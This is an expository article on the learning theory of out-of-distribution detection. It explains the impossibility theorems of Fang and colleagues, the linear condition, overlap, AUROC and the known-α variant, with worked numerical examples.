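# When can out-of-distribution detection be learned? The impossibility theorems and the ways around them

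## The detection problem and what it means to learn it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Classifiers need it because an ordinary classifier assigns one of its known labels to every input. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, will give one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number. An OOD detector is a rule that flags such an input so that a person or another system can deal with it.

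The wrong label often comes with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They worried about cases like medical diagnosis, where a model may confidently classify a case it should pass to a doctor.

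Researchers have since built many detectors, and some do well on standard test sets, but those results don't guarantee that a detector will work on other data. The training data contain examples of the ten known kinds but none of the eleventh, which could be anything. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no algorithm can learn from such data a detector that works nearly as well as possible whatever the eleventh kind is. They also found conditions under which an algorithm can.

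### Two distributions and three risks

Write P for the in-distribution (ID), the distribution behind the training data. It is a distribution over pairs of an input and a label, and the labels run from 1 to K, with K = 10 for the photographs. Write Q for the distribution of the unfamiliar inputs. In use the classifier meets a mixture of the two,

(1 − α)P + αQ,

where α, the OOD share, is the fraction of test inputs that come from Q. A pair (P, Q), together with α where it matters, is a domain. A detector h gives each input either one of the K class labels or the extra label K + 1, which means "none of these". One extra label is enough, since nobody asks the detector to sort the unfamiliar inputs any further. When K = 1 the problem reduces to novelty detection, where the only decision is whether an input belongs to the one known class. With more classes it also goes by the name of open-set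 recognition or open-set learning.

A loss function assigns a cost to each wrong label and zero to the right one. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which counts every mistake as 1. Under it, the ID risk R_in(h) is the probability that h mislabels an input from P. That can happen in two ways: the detector takes a cat for a dog, or it flags the cat as unfamiliar. The OOD risk R_out(h) is the probability that h accepts an input from Q as a member of some known class. The α-risk is their weighted average:

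R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

One of the experiments by Fang and colleagues uses an artificial problem simple enough to work out by hand. The inputs are points in the plane. Each of ten classes fills its own 4-by-4 square, and the squares lie in a row with 20-unit gaps between them. ID points are spread evenly over the squares, and OOD points are spread evenly over a 222-by-5 strip that covers the upper half of every square. The covered halves have a total area of 80, about 7.2% of the strip's 1,110.

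Consider two detectors. One accepts every point inside a square, with the label of that square, and flags everything else. It never errs on ID points, so its ID risk is 0, and it wrongly accepts the OOD points that land in a square, so its OOD risk is 0.072. The other accepts only the lower halves of the squares. It flags half of all ID points and lets no OOD point through, which gives risks of 0.5 and 0. Their α-risks are:

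| OOD share α | Accept whole squares | Accept lower halves only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.450 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.250 |
| 0.95 | 0.068 | 0.025 |

The detector that accepts whole squares is optimal when α is below about 0.87, and the stricter one is optimal above that value. In a second version of the problem, the strip is 100 units away from the squares, and the detector that accepts whole squares makes no mistakes at any value of α.

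### What learning theory guarantees for ordinary classification

Ordinary supervised classification is the case α = 0. A learner picks its rule from a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of candidates such as all the rules a given neural network can implement as its weights vary. The learner cannot compute a candidate's true risk R, which is an expectation over an unknown distribution, but it can compute R̂, the candidate's average loss on the training sample. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the candidate with the lowest R̂.

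ERM can go wrong when the class is very rich. A rule that has memorised the sample has an average loss of zero and may be useless on anything new. Uniform convergence rules this out. It holds when, for a large enough sample, R̂ lies within a small ε of R for all the candidates in H at once. Let ĥ be the rule that ERM picks and h* the best rule in the class. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

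The outer steps use uniform convergence. The middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest sample average.

For yes/no rules, the VC dimension of H (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) determines whether uniform convergence holds. It is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in H can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" inside some interval of the number line and "no" outside it can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points in every way, because no interval contains the outer two and excludes the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) cover in detail in *Understanding Machine Learning*, applies to yes/no rules under the 0–1 loss. The University of Washington's *Lecture 14* lists the conditions that the theorem shows to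 be equivalent: H has finite VC dimension, uniform convergence holds, ERM succeeds, and some successful learner exists.

"Success" here means agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. With high probability, the learner comes close to the best rule in H. "Agnostic" means that the best rule need not be perfect. The guarantee holds for every distribution, with the same sample size for all of them. Someone training a classifier therefore doesn't need to know where the data come from, as long as the test data come from the same place. The theorem covers the usual feed-forward neural networks because they have finite VC dimension.

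This argument doesn't carry over to OOD detection because a sample from P contains no inputs from Q. An average over the sample estimates R_in, but nothing in the sample estimates R_out. A finite VC dimension is therefore no longer enough to guarantee learnability, and Fang and colleagues showed that under mild conditions it is insufficient even when P and Q never overlap.

### From an open problem to a definition

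The search for a guarantee began in open-set learning, where earlier bounds required test samples during training. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gave the first bound for a learner that is given only data from the known classes. The method scatters artificial points over the input space, evenly by default, and treats those far from the training data as stand-ins for the unknown classes. Under the paper's assumptions, the error shrinks at close to 1/√n for n training examples, about as fast as in ordinary classification.

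Those assumptions were strong. One of them, roughly, is that H contains rules that separate the known from the unknown without error. The guarantee was also weaker than the agnostic one. For each fixed tolerance there is an algorithm that comes within that tolerance of the best rule, but a smaller tolerance may require a different algorithm, and the sample size needed may depend on the distribution. Fang and colleagues listed open problems, including what happens without the separation assumption and whether full agnostic PAC learnability is possible.

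Zhen Fang, Jie Lu and Feng Liu, with three new co-authors, took up the second of these in the 2022 paper and called the 2021 assumptions "very strong and unpractical". The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) praised its impossibility theorems as easy to apply when checking whether detection is feasible in a practical setting.

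The definition at the centre of the 2022 paper runs as follows. An algorithm A takes a sample S of n labelled examples, all from P, and returns a detector A(S) from the class H. Fix a domain space, meaning the set of domains that the learner must be able to handle. OOD detection is learnable in that space for H if there exist one algorithm A and one sequence ε(n), falling to zero as n grows, such that for every domain in the space

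E_S [ R(A(S)) − inf R(h) ] ≤ ε(n).

R is the risk on the test mixture, which is the α-risk at the domain's own α. The infimum is the lowest risk that detectors in H reach or approach, so the bracket is the excess risk, or how much worse the learnt detector does than the best in H. If every detector in H performs badly on a domain, that does not count against A. E_S averages over random draws of the training sample.

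The definition is strong because the algorithm and the rate must be fixed first and then work for every domain in the space. A weaker definition would let the necessary sample size depend on the domain. If α is 0 in every domain, the definition reduces to agnostic PAC learnability. The definition bounds the expected excess risk, while PAC learning bounds the excess risk with high probability, but Fang and colleagues prove the two forms equivalent. By Markov's inequality, if the expected excess is ε(n), the probability that the excess reaches t is at most ε(n)/t. Conversely, if the excess stays below t with probability 1 − δ, its expectation is at most t + Mδ, where M is the largest possible loss.

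The OOD share α needs separate treatment because the training data contain no information about it. A program that reads digits on forms might meet a stray letter once in ten thousand forms at one office and on every third form at another, even with the same training set. Fang and colleagues therefore define a strong version of learnability, in which the bound must hold for every α from 0 to 1. They show that ordinary learnability already implies the strong version if the domain space is closed under changes of α, meaning that whenever it contains a domain, it also contains the same P and Q mixed in every other proportion with α below 1. A limit argument covers α = 1. Most of their theorems concern spaces of this kind.

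The algorithm receives only a sample from P, which does not depend on α, so it must return a single detector that is near-optimal for every α. This is impossible in the first version of the squares problem, because the right decision on the covered halves reverses at α = 0.87. The first impossibility theorem generalises this conflict.

### Scores, thresholds and measures of success

Detectors in practice mostly start from an ordinary K-class network and compute a score from its output. The network produces K numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

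p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_c exp(f_c(x)),

and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a measure of how familiar the input is. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), credit that paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" (Hendrycks is one of the survey's co-authors). The main alternative is the energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*:

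E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)/T),

where T is a temperature, equal to 1 in the simplest case. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy, so the score in use is −E(x).

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant. A two-class network with logits (2, 0) gives a top probability of 0.88, and so does one with logits (12, 10), but their energies are −2.13 and −12.13. Liu and colleagues compared the scores that a ten-class photograph classifier gave to a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number. The top softmax probabilities were 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Both scores remain in use, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes them in its evaluation of OOD detectors for plant-disease classifiers.

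Fixing a threshold τ turns a score into a detector. Inputs that score above τ pass as ID and go on to the ordinary classifier, and the rest are flagged. The threshold is usually set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires only ID data. Fang and colleagues did this with the energy score in their squares experiment, after training a small four-layer network on up to 25,000 points. Their theory also covers such detectors, because once the score and threshold are fixed, each setting of the network's weights gives one accept-or-flag rule, and these rules together form a hypothesis class.

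Plain accuracy is a poor way to compare scores. If one test input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that flags nothing is right about that distinction 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel turned instead to the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs that pass against the share of OOD inputs that pass, as the threshold moves. The area under it has a direct meaning. Draw x from P and x′ from Q, and let s be the score. Then

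AUROC = Pr[s(x) > s(x′)] + ½ Pr[s(x) = s(x′)].

Suppose three ID inputs score 11, 8 and 6, and two OOD inputs score 7 and 5. The ID input scores higher in five of the six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so the digit classifier reached an AUROC of 90% despite its 91% confidence in pure noise, because real digits mostly scored even higher.

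The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass at the threshold where 95% of ID inputs pass. It equals the detector's OOD risk at that threshold, so lower is better. The two measures can rank detectors differently. With the photograph classifier as the base and house numbers as the OOD data, Liu and colleagues found that switching from softmax to energy lowered the FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6%, but the AUROC also fell, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

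Neither measure depends on α, since each is computed from P and Q separately. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended journal version of the 2022 paper, also defines learnability for AUROC. This definition requires one algorithm's expected shortfall from the highest AUROC available in its class of scores to fall to zero at a single rate across all domains. The paper proves impossibility theorems for this version too, so switching to ranking does not remove the difficulty, even though it drops the demand for good performance at every α.

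## Why overlapping distributions make detection unlearnable

When P and Q overlap, some inputs could have come from either distribution. Whether a detector should accept such an input depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. In 2022, Fang and colleagues turned this observation into an impossibility proof using what they call the linear condition. Every learnable problem satisfies this condition, but under mild assumptions, overlapping distributions violate it.

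### The linear condition

Write R*_in for the lowest ID risk that the detectors in H reach or approach, R*_out for the lowest OOD risk, and R*(α) for the lowest α-risk. The linear condition is that, for every domain in the space and every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

R*(α) = (1 − α) R*_in + α R*_out.

The left side is never smaller than the right, because no detector has an ID risk below R*_in or an OOD risk below R*_out. It is larger when no single detector comes close to both minima.

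On a graph of risk against α, each detector is a straight line from its ID risk at α = 0 to its OOD risk at α = 1. The best achievable risk, R*(α), is the height of the lowest line at each α. R*(α) is straight if one detector is best at every α, but if different detectors are best at different values of α, it bends and rises above the straight line between its endpoints.

To see why learnability requires the condition, suppose that an algorithm A learns to detect in some domain space, and that the space is closed under changes of α, so that it contains each P and Q in every proportion. The algorithm receives a sample S of size n from P. Its expected α-risk is

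g_n(α) = (1 − α) E[R_in(A(S))] + α E[R_out(A(S))].

The sample and the algorithm don't depend on α, so neither do the two expectations. For each n, g_n is therefore a straight line in α.

Learnability means that g_n(α) lies between R*(α) and R*(α) + ε(n) at every α, where ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. The straight lines g_n therefore converge to R*(α), so R*(α) is also a straight line. It equals R*_in at α = 0 and approaches R*_out as α goes to 1, and the only straight line that does this is the right-hand side of the linear condition.

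The same reasoning gives a minimum size for the failure. Suppose that at some α the best achievable risk exceeds the right-hand side by Δ. Let a be the amount by which the learner's expected ID risk exceeds R*_in, and b the amount by which its expected OOD risk exceeds R*_out. Since g_n(α) cannot be lower than R*(α),

(1 − α)a + αb ≥ Δ,

and so a or b must be at least Δ. The learner then has an excess risk of at least Δ when α is 0 or when α is close to 1. This holds for every n, so more training data cannot remove the problem.

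Fang and colleagues also prove a version for several out-distributions. If the space contains every mixture of P with Q_1, …, Q_l, the best achievable risk must be linear in all the mixing weights together. The proof is the same, and this version applies even when P and Q do not overlap.

### Why the condition is sufficient for a single domain

If the space contains only one pair (P, Q), mixed in every proportion, the linear condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Take a detector h whose α-risk at α = 0.5 is within ε of the best. Under the linear condition the best is ½R*_in + ½R*_out, so

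½(R_in(h) − R*_in) + ½(R_out(h) − R*_out) ≤ ε.

Both brackets are at least zero, so neither can exceed 2ε. A detector that is nearly optimal at α = 0.5 is therefore nearly optimal for ID risk and OOD risk separately, which makes it nearly optimal at every α.

The learning algorithm can then ignore the training data. For each sample size n, it returns a detector chosen in advance whose ID and OOD risks are both within 2/n of their minima. The definition of learnability permits this because it allows any rule that maps samples to detectors. With only one possible pair (P, Q), both distributions are fixed in advance, so there is nothing about them to learn from the data.

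The consequence is that when the linear condition fails for a single pair, full knowledge of P and Q doesn't help. The learner could have exact formulas for both distributions and would still fail, because it doesn't know α. (With several out-distributions for the same P, one detector must be nearly optimal for all of them, a requirement that Fang and colleagues call the compatibility condition.)

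### How overlap breaks the condition

Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. There is one known class, and each detector accepts every input up to some threshold t and flags the rest. For a threshold in the overlap, between 0.5 and 1, the ID risk is 1 − t, the share of P above t, and the OOD risk is t − 0.5, the share of Q below t.

| Detector | ID risk | OOD risk | α-risk at 0.1 | α-risk at 0.5 | α-risk at 0.9 |
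|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, accepts the whole overlap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| t = 0.75, accepts half of it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| t = 0.5, rejects the whole overlap | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Best achievable | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Right-hand side of the linear condition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best α-risk is 0.5·min(α, 1 − α). It rises from 0 to 0.25 at α = 0.5 and then falls back to 0, but the linear condition requires it to be 0 at every α. Accepting the whole overlap is optimal at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.9 it has a risk of 0.45 when the best possible is 0.05. Rejecting the whole overlap is optimal at α = 0.9 and has a risk of 0.45 at α = 0.1. The compromise at t = 0.75 has a risk of 0.25 at every α, so its excess risk approaches 0.25 as α approaches 0 or 1. By the bound above, no learner can guarantee a smaller excess risk.

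Fang and colleagues prove a general theorem that detection is unlearnable if the domain space is closed under changes of α and contains a domain where P and Q overlap, with R*_in and R*_out both zero on that domain. "Overlap" means that both distributions have positive density on a region of positive size. A single shared point, such as the common endpoint of two intervals, counts only if both distributions give it positive probability.

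The proof generalises the interval example. Within the overlap there is a region of some positive size s on which both densities are at least 1/m, for some number m. Every detector must either accept or flag each input there. If it flags the input, it is wrong whenever the input came from P, and if it accepts, it is wrong whenever the input came from Q. Under the 0–1 loss its α-risk is therefore at least

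min(α, 1 − α) · s/m,

which is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1. But the linear condition requires the best α-risk to be zero, because R*_in and R*_out are both zero. So the condition fails, and detection is unlearnable. In the interval example m is 1 and s is 0.5, and the bound equals the best achievable risk exactly.

The theorem establishes that the excess risk doesn't fall to zero, but it can still be small. If we shift Q to the right until the overlap has width w instead of 0.5, the best α-risk becomes w·min(α, 1 − α). A threshold in the middle of the overlap then keeps the excess risk at or below w/2 for every α. With an overlap of 0.01, the excess risk is at most half a percentage point, which few users would notice, even though detection is still unlearnable by the definition.

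### When the assumptions hold

The assumption that R*_out is zero is easy to satisfy, since a detector that flags everything has no OOD risk. The assumption that R*_in is zero requires a detector that accepts and labels ID inputs without error. With one known class (K = 1), accepting everything is enough. Neural networks can represent both detectors, as can rules that threshold a softmax or energy score. Fang and colleagues prove that for these classes of detector, any overlap makes detection unlearnable when K = 1.

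With several known classes, the assumption can fail because the classes may overlap, which makes some ID errors unavoidable. The theorem then doesn't apply. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some special cases of this kind, even though P and Q overlap.

Detection can be learnable despite overlap if flagging an ID input incurs a smaller loss than mislabelling it. Suppose that two known classes are equally likely throughout the overlap, that a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, and that flagging an ID input incurs a loss of 0.4. Accepting an ID input in the overlap incurs an average loss of 0.5, since half the labels will be wrong. Flagging therefore lowers both the ID risk and the OOD risk, and one detector can minimise both. The linear condition holds for that pair (P, Q), so detection is learnable for it. Under the 0–1 loss, however, flagging an ID input incurs the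 same loss as a wrong label. Accepting then gives a lower ID risk, because a guess among the known labels is sometimes right, and the two risks conflict again.

It is harder to say how often real problems involve overlap. Fang and colleagues suggest that it may occur in near-OOD problems, where the unfamiliar data resemble the training data. One of their examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, as the ID data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection, as the OOD data. But a photograph of a lorry may look like a photograph of a tractor even if no single image could come from both distributions. The theorem applies only if some images have positive probability density under both.

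### The space of all domains

Unlike ordinary classification, OOD detection has no learning guarantee that holds for every distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that it is unlearnable in the space of all domains whenever H contains two detectors that disagree about whether to accept or flag some input. Even a class of only two detectors can therefore be too rich to learn, although two-member classes are about the easiest case in ordinary classification.

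To prove this, let h₁ and h₂ be the two detectors, and let x be an input that h₁ accepts with label y and h₂ flags. Choose P so that it always produces x with label y, and Q so that it always produces x. Then h₁ has zero ID risk, h₂ has zero OOD risk, and the distributions overlap at x, so the overlap theorem applies. Under the 0–1 loss, the best α-risk is min(α, 1 − α), which is 0.5 at α = 0.5, but the linear condition requires it to be 0.

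The theorem has no further requirements. If all detectors in H accepted exactly the same inputs, they would have the same OOD risk under the 0–1 loss, and the learner would only have to classify ID inputs.

This proof uses a domain in which P and Q produce the same input every time, so nobody would expect a detector to tell them apart. The proof shows that a guarantee for OOD detection needs some restriction on the distributions, but it gives no reason to think that detection fails on the distributions found in practice.

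### The simulation

Fang and colleagues say that an experiment motivated the linear condition. The experiment uses both versions of the squares problem from the previous section, one with overlap and one without.

They drew 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 training points from the squares and 25,000 OOD points from the strip. The classifier was a four-layer, fully connected network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer and ten outputs. They trained it only on ID data for up to 10,000 steps, using squared-error loss and the whole training set at each step. They then applied the energy score with the usual 95% threshold. They repeated this 20 times for each setting and plotted the average α-risk against α, alongside the lowest achievable α-risk.

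With overlap, the best achievable risk rises to about 0.063 at α ≈ 0.87, where the stricter detector becomes the better one, and then falls. The energy detector's measured risk was a straight line for all three sample sizes, so it could not match this curve. Without overlap, the best achievable risk is a straight line at zero. The detector's risk was again a straight line, and Fang and colleagues conclude that it may approximate the optimum in this case.

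The experiment illustrates the linear condition but is weak evidence for anything beyond it. The risk of any detector chosen without reference to α is linear in α, so the measured lines had to be straight. The version without overlap doesn't show successful learning either. A threshold that passes 95% of ID points flags the other 5%, so the ID risk stays near 0.05 or above however much training data is used, while the optimum is zero. A consistent learner would have to relax the threshold as the sample grew.

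### The same result for rankings

For a single pair (P, Q), AUROC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on α. In the overlapping squares problem, the best score ranks the lower halves of the squares highest, the upper halves next and everything else last. Its AUROC is 0.98, and it is optimal for every α, even though overlap makes the right threshold depend on α.

The difficulty returns when Q can vary. In the 2024 version of the paper, Fang and colleagues consider two domains with the same in-distribution P and different out-distributions Q and Q′. Write AUC*(Q) for the highest AUROC that scores in the class reach or approach when the OOD inputs come from Q. The linear condition for AUROC is that for every mixing weight λ from 0 up to but not including 1,

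AUC*(λQ + (1 − λ)Q′) = λ AUC*(Q) + (1 − λ) AUC*(Q′).

Learnability requires this for a similar reason as before. The training sample comes from P, so the learner must choose its score without knowing whether the OOD inputs will come from Q or Q′. For any fixed score, the AUROC on the mixture is the weighted average of its AUROCs on Q and Q′. A learner that comes close to the maximum AUROC on both Q and Q′ therefore comes close to the right-hand side on the mixture. No score's AUROC on the mixture can exceed the right-hand side, so the two sides must be equal.

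The condition fails in an example with two inputs, a and b. Let P produce each of them half the time, let Q always produce a, and let Q′ always produce b. If the OOD inputs come from Q, the best score ranks b above a. Half of the ID inputs are b and rank above the OOD input, and the other half tie with it, so the AUROC is 0.75. For Q′, the best score ranks a above b and also reaches 0.75. The condition therefore requires an AUROC of 0.75 on an equal mixture of Q and Q′. But that mixture is identical to P, so the ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution and no score can exceed 0.5.

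A learner that sees only P cannot know which input will be OOD. If it ranks b above a and the OOD inputs come from Q′, its AUROC is 0.25. If it ranks the two inputs equally, its AUROC is 0.5 whichever input is OOD, which is 0.25 below the best possible.

The example is enough to prove the impossibility theorem for all domains under AUROC. Fang and colleagues require only that the class contain two scores that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, and those inputs can serve as a and b. They also prove a more general overlap result, which applies if the class contains the best possible rankings for Q and for Q′, and if each out-distribution overlaps a part of P that the other doesn't reach. For scores computed by neural networks, they show that two out-distributions concentrated on different points of a discrete P are enough to make detection unlearnable.

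Fang and colleagues describe the AUROC condition as the weaker of their two necessary conditions. For a single pair (P, Q), detection is learnable if and only if the condition on risk holds. They found no equally strong condition for AUROC, and some of their later results for risk have no AUROC counterpart.

### What changes when α is known

The overlap theorem for risk assumes that the learner does not know α. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a definition in which α is fixed and known to the learner in advance. They point out that the overlap argument then fails, and that detection can be learnable in some spaces with overlapping distributions. In the interval example, a learner that knows α is 0.1 achieves the best possible risk, 0.05, by accepting the whole overlap.

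Detection can remain learnable when P is unknown as well. Let P be uniform on [0, c] and Q uniform on [c/2, 3c/2], for some unknown c > 0. The learner uses the largest training input as its estimate of c. If α is at most 0.5, it accepts everything up to that estimate, and otherwise everything up to half of it. On average the estimate falls short of c by c/(n + 1), and the expected excess risk is at most 1/(n + 1) for every c. The distributions overlap in every domain of this space and the learner has no OOD data, but it succeeds because it is given α and the position of Q relative to P.

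The theorem for all domains also changes when α is known, because two different accept/flag rules are no longer enough for impossibility. Suppose there is one known class and H contains only two detectors, one that accepts everything and one that flags everything. Their α-risks are α and 1 − α on every domain. A learner that knows α can pick the better detector without any data, but a learner that doesn't know α cannot succeed.

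Richer classes remain unlearnable in the space of all domains. The earlier example with inputs a and b shows this if α is 0.5 and H also contains a detector that flags only a and another that flags only b. Whether Q always produces a or always produces b, the best detector flags only that input and has a risk of 0.25. But each detector in H has an average risk of 0.5 over the two cases, so the learner has an excess risk of at least 0.25 in one of them, even though it knows α exactly. The lack of OOD data alone makes detection unlearnable here, as it does in the AUROC theorem.

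Which definition is better is debatable. The OOD share α varies from one use to another, which is one reason to require good performance at every α. Garov and Chaudhuri reply that, when some error is unavoidable, this requirement makes learning practically impossible except under unrealistic assumptions. A user may also know α roughly, or could estimate it from a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

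They also object to the α-risk itself. Even someone who knows P, Q and α cannot be sure which distribution an input in the overlap came from, so it makes little sense to penalise a detector for guessing wrongly. A deterministic classifier will also treat identical inputs the same way, whichever distribution they came from. This objection seems right for truly indistinguishable inputs, and it suggests that some of the risk in the overlap theorem corresponds to no practical harm. It is weaker if the detector is meant to identify where an input came from.

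Knowing α matters only when some error is unavoidable. Garov and Chaudhuri call a problem realisable if, for every domain in the space, detectors in H reach or approach zero risk. They prove that a realisable problem is learnable with a known α exactly when it is learnable for all values of α. To get ID and OOD risks below ε, it is enough to bring the α-risk at the known α below ε·min(α, 1 − α). For example, at α = 0.1 an α-risk below 0.005 guarantees an ID risk below 0.006 and an OOD risk below 0.05. The same detector then works at every other α. Overlapping distributions are never realisable, because the overlap puts a positive lower bound on the risk. If P and Q have disjoint supports and H contains a perfect detector for each pair, knowing α does not help, and any remaining difficulty comes from the missing OOD data.

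## Does the result depend on empirical risk minimisation? Uniform convergence and stability

When every training input is ID, flagging one as OOD can't reduce the training error under the 0–1 loss. A detector that accepts everything and applies the best available classifier does as well on the training data as any detector can, so empirical risk minimisation (ERM) doesn't require flagging anything. Replacing ERM with another training principle would not avoid the impossibility theorems, because they cover every algorithm that learns from ID data alone, whatever it minimises.

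### What ERM does with ID data

Suppose there is one known class, and P is uniform over two intervals, [0, 1] and [2, 3]. The learner has 99 training points. The OOD inputs come either from Q, which is uniform on [4, 5], or from Q′, which is uniform on [1.2, 1.8], inside the gap between the ID intervals. Four possible rules have these average risks:

| Rule | Training error | ID risk | OOD risk for Q | OOD risk for Q′ |
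|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept the smallest interval containing all training points | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | almost exactly 1 |
| Accept only the training points themselves | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four rules have zero training error, so they are forms of ERM. Accepting everything is only one way to minimise the training error, and the OOD risk depends on how the learner chooses among detectors that agree on the training points.

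Uniform convergence holds for intervals, so every interval's training error is close to its ID risk once the sample is large. It fails for finite sets of points, which form a class of infinite VC dimension, so the rule that accepts only the training points can overfit. Uniform convergence gives no guarantee about the OOD risk in either case.

ERM can be part of a successful method. Fang and colleagues prove one of their positive results with a rule that fixes a set of reference points in the input space and then, among the detectors with zero training error, chooses the one that flags the most reference points. The result assumes that H contains a perfect detector for every domain and has a finite Natarajan dimension, a multiclass counterpart of the VC dimension. It also assumes that an equal mixture of P and Q has a density relative to a fixed finite measure, and that this density lies between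 1/b and b for some constant b.

Both density limits matter. The upper one prevents Q from concentrating in a region too small for the reference points to represent. The lower one prevents P from spreading so thinly over a large region that a detector could flag the whole region at almost no cost in ID risk. Uniform convergence then controls the ID risk, and the assumptions about density link the reference points to the OOD risk. (ERM also works again when density level estimation is recast as classification, a method that belongs with generative models.)

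Detectors often don't minimise the training error. The usual 95% threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs, although a lower threshold would make fewer errors on the training data. If the theorems were only about ERM, they would not apply to such a detector.

### Every algorithm counts

The definition of learnability allows the algorithm to be any function from ID samples to detectors in H. It doesn't limit the training objective or the computing time, and the algorithm doesn't have to use its data, as in the case of a single pair (P, Q).

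Fang and colleagues use this freedom again for domain spaces with finitely many possible in-distributions. Their algorithm stores one reference sample for each possible P and compares the training data with each sample using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions. It then returns a detector prepared in advance for the closest match, without searching for the detector with the lowest training error. The algorithm learns if the inputs are bounded and the compatibility condition holds, meaning that for each P, one detector is nearly optimal for every Q that can accompany it.

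The proof for overlapping distributions is equally general. It relies on two facts, that the training sample doesn't depend on α and that the risk of a fixed detector is linear in α. A new loss function, a regulariser or an ensemble changes the function from samples to detectors, but both facts still hold. They also hold for a network pretrained on other data, as long as its designer has to choose it before knowing the domain. The proof also covers randomised algorithms, because the same argument applies to their expected risks. For AUROC, Fang and colleagues define an algorithm as any function from samples to scores, so the theorems about ranking are just as general.

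When P and Q have disjoint supports, the hypothesis class plays a larger role. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable in the space of all such domains if three conditions hold:

- The accept-or-flag rules in H have a finite VC dimension.
- For every input, some detector in H flags it.
- There is no upper limit on how many inputs a detector in H can accept.

In the proof, the finite VC dimension ensures that H lacks some of the accept-or-flag patterns the learner would need.

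A small example shows how a missing pattern can prevent learning. Let H contain the rules that accept everything below some threshold and the rules that accept everything above some threshold, which gives it a VC dimension of 2. Let P always produce 0, Q always produce 1, and Q′ always produce −1. H contains a perfect detector for P and Q and another for P and Q′, but none that works for both pairs, since any rule in H that accepts 0 also accepts 1 or −1. The training data are all zeros in both domains, so a learner cannot tell them apart. With α = 0.5, every learner therefore has a risk of at least 0.25 on one of the two domains.

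Adding a detector that accepts only inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 would solve this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri state that the exact choice of H does not affect learnability in realisable problems. This makes sense if the learner may return any detector, but the example contradicts it if the learner must return a member of H.

Enlarging H, however, does not always make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection remains unlearnable in the space of all domains with disjoint supports even when H contains every possible detector, because a finite sample can leave too many possibilities for P. The following argument shows this for any learner, including one that knows α.

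Pick M numbers at random from [0, 1] and let P be uniform on them. Pick another M numbers in the same way and let Q be uniform on those. The two sets almost surely have no number in common. If M is much larger than the sample size n, a new ID input is almost certainly a number that the learner hasn't seen. Given the training data, an unseen ID number is just a random number from [0, 1], and so is an OOD input. The detector therefore accepts both with the same probability, p. Its OOD risk is p, and its ID risk is at least (1 − n/M)(1 − p), which gives

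α-risk ≥ (1 − n/M) · min(α, 1 − α).

This bound holds on average over the random choice of the two sets, so at least one pair of sets is as bad. As M grows, the bound approaches min(α, 1 − α), a risk that a learner that knows α can achieve without any data. The best possible risk is zero, because some detector accepts exactly the first set.

The argument shows that no single sample size suffices for every domain, because M is chosen after n. Garov and Chaudhuri prove the stronger result that learning fails even if the sample size may depend on the domain. In their theorem, no learning rule, even a randomised one, achieves an expected risk below α(1 − α) on all domains with disjoint supports.

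### Learnability without uniform convergence

There is precedent for hoping that another principle might succeed where ERM fails. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) found learning problems in which uniform convergence and ERM both fail but another algorithm succeeds. Fang and colleagues took the form of their definition of learnability from this paper, including its broad notion of an algorithm.

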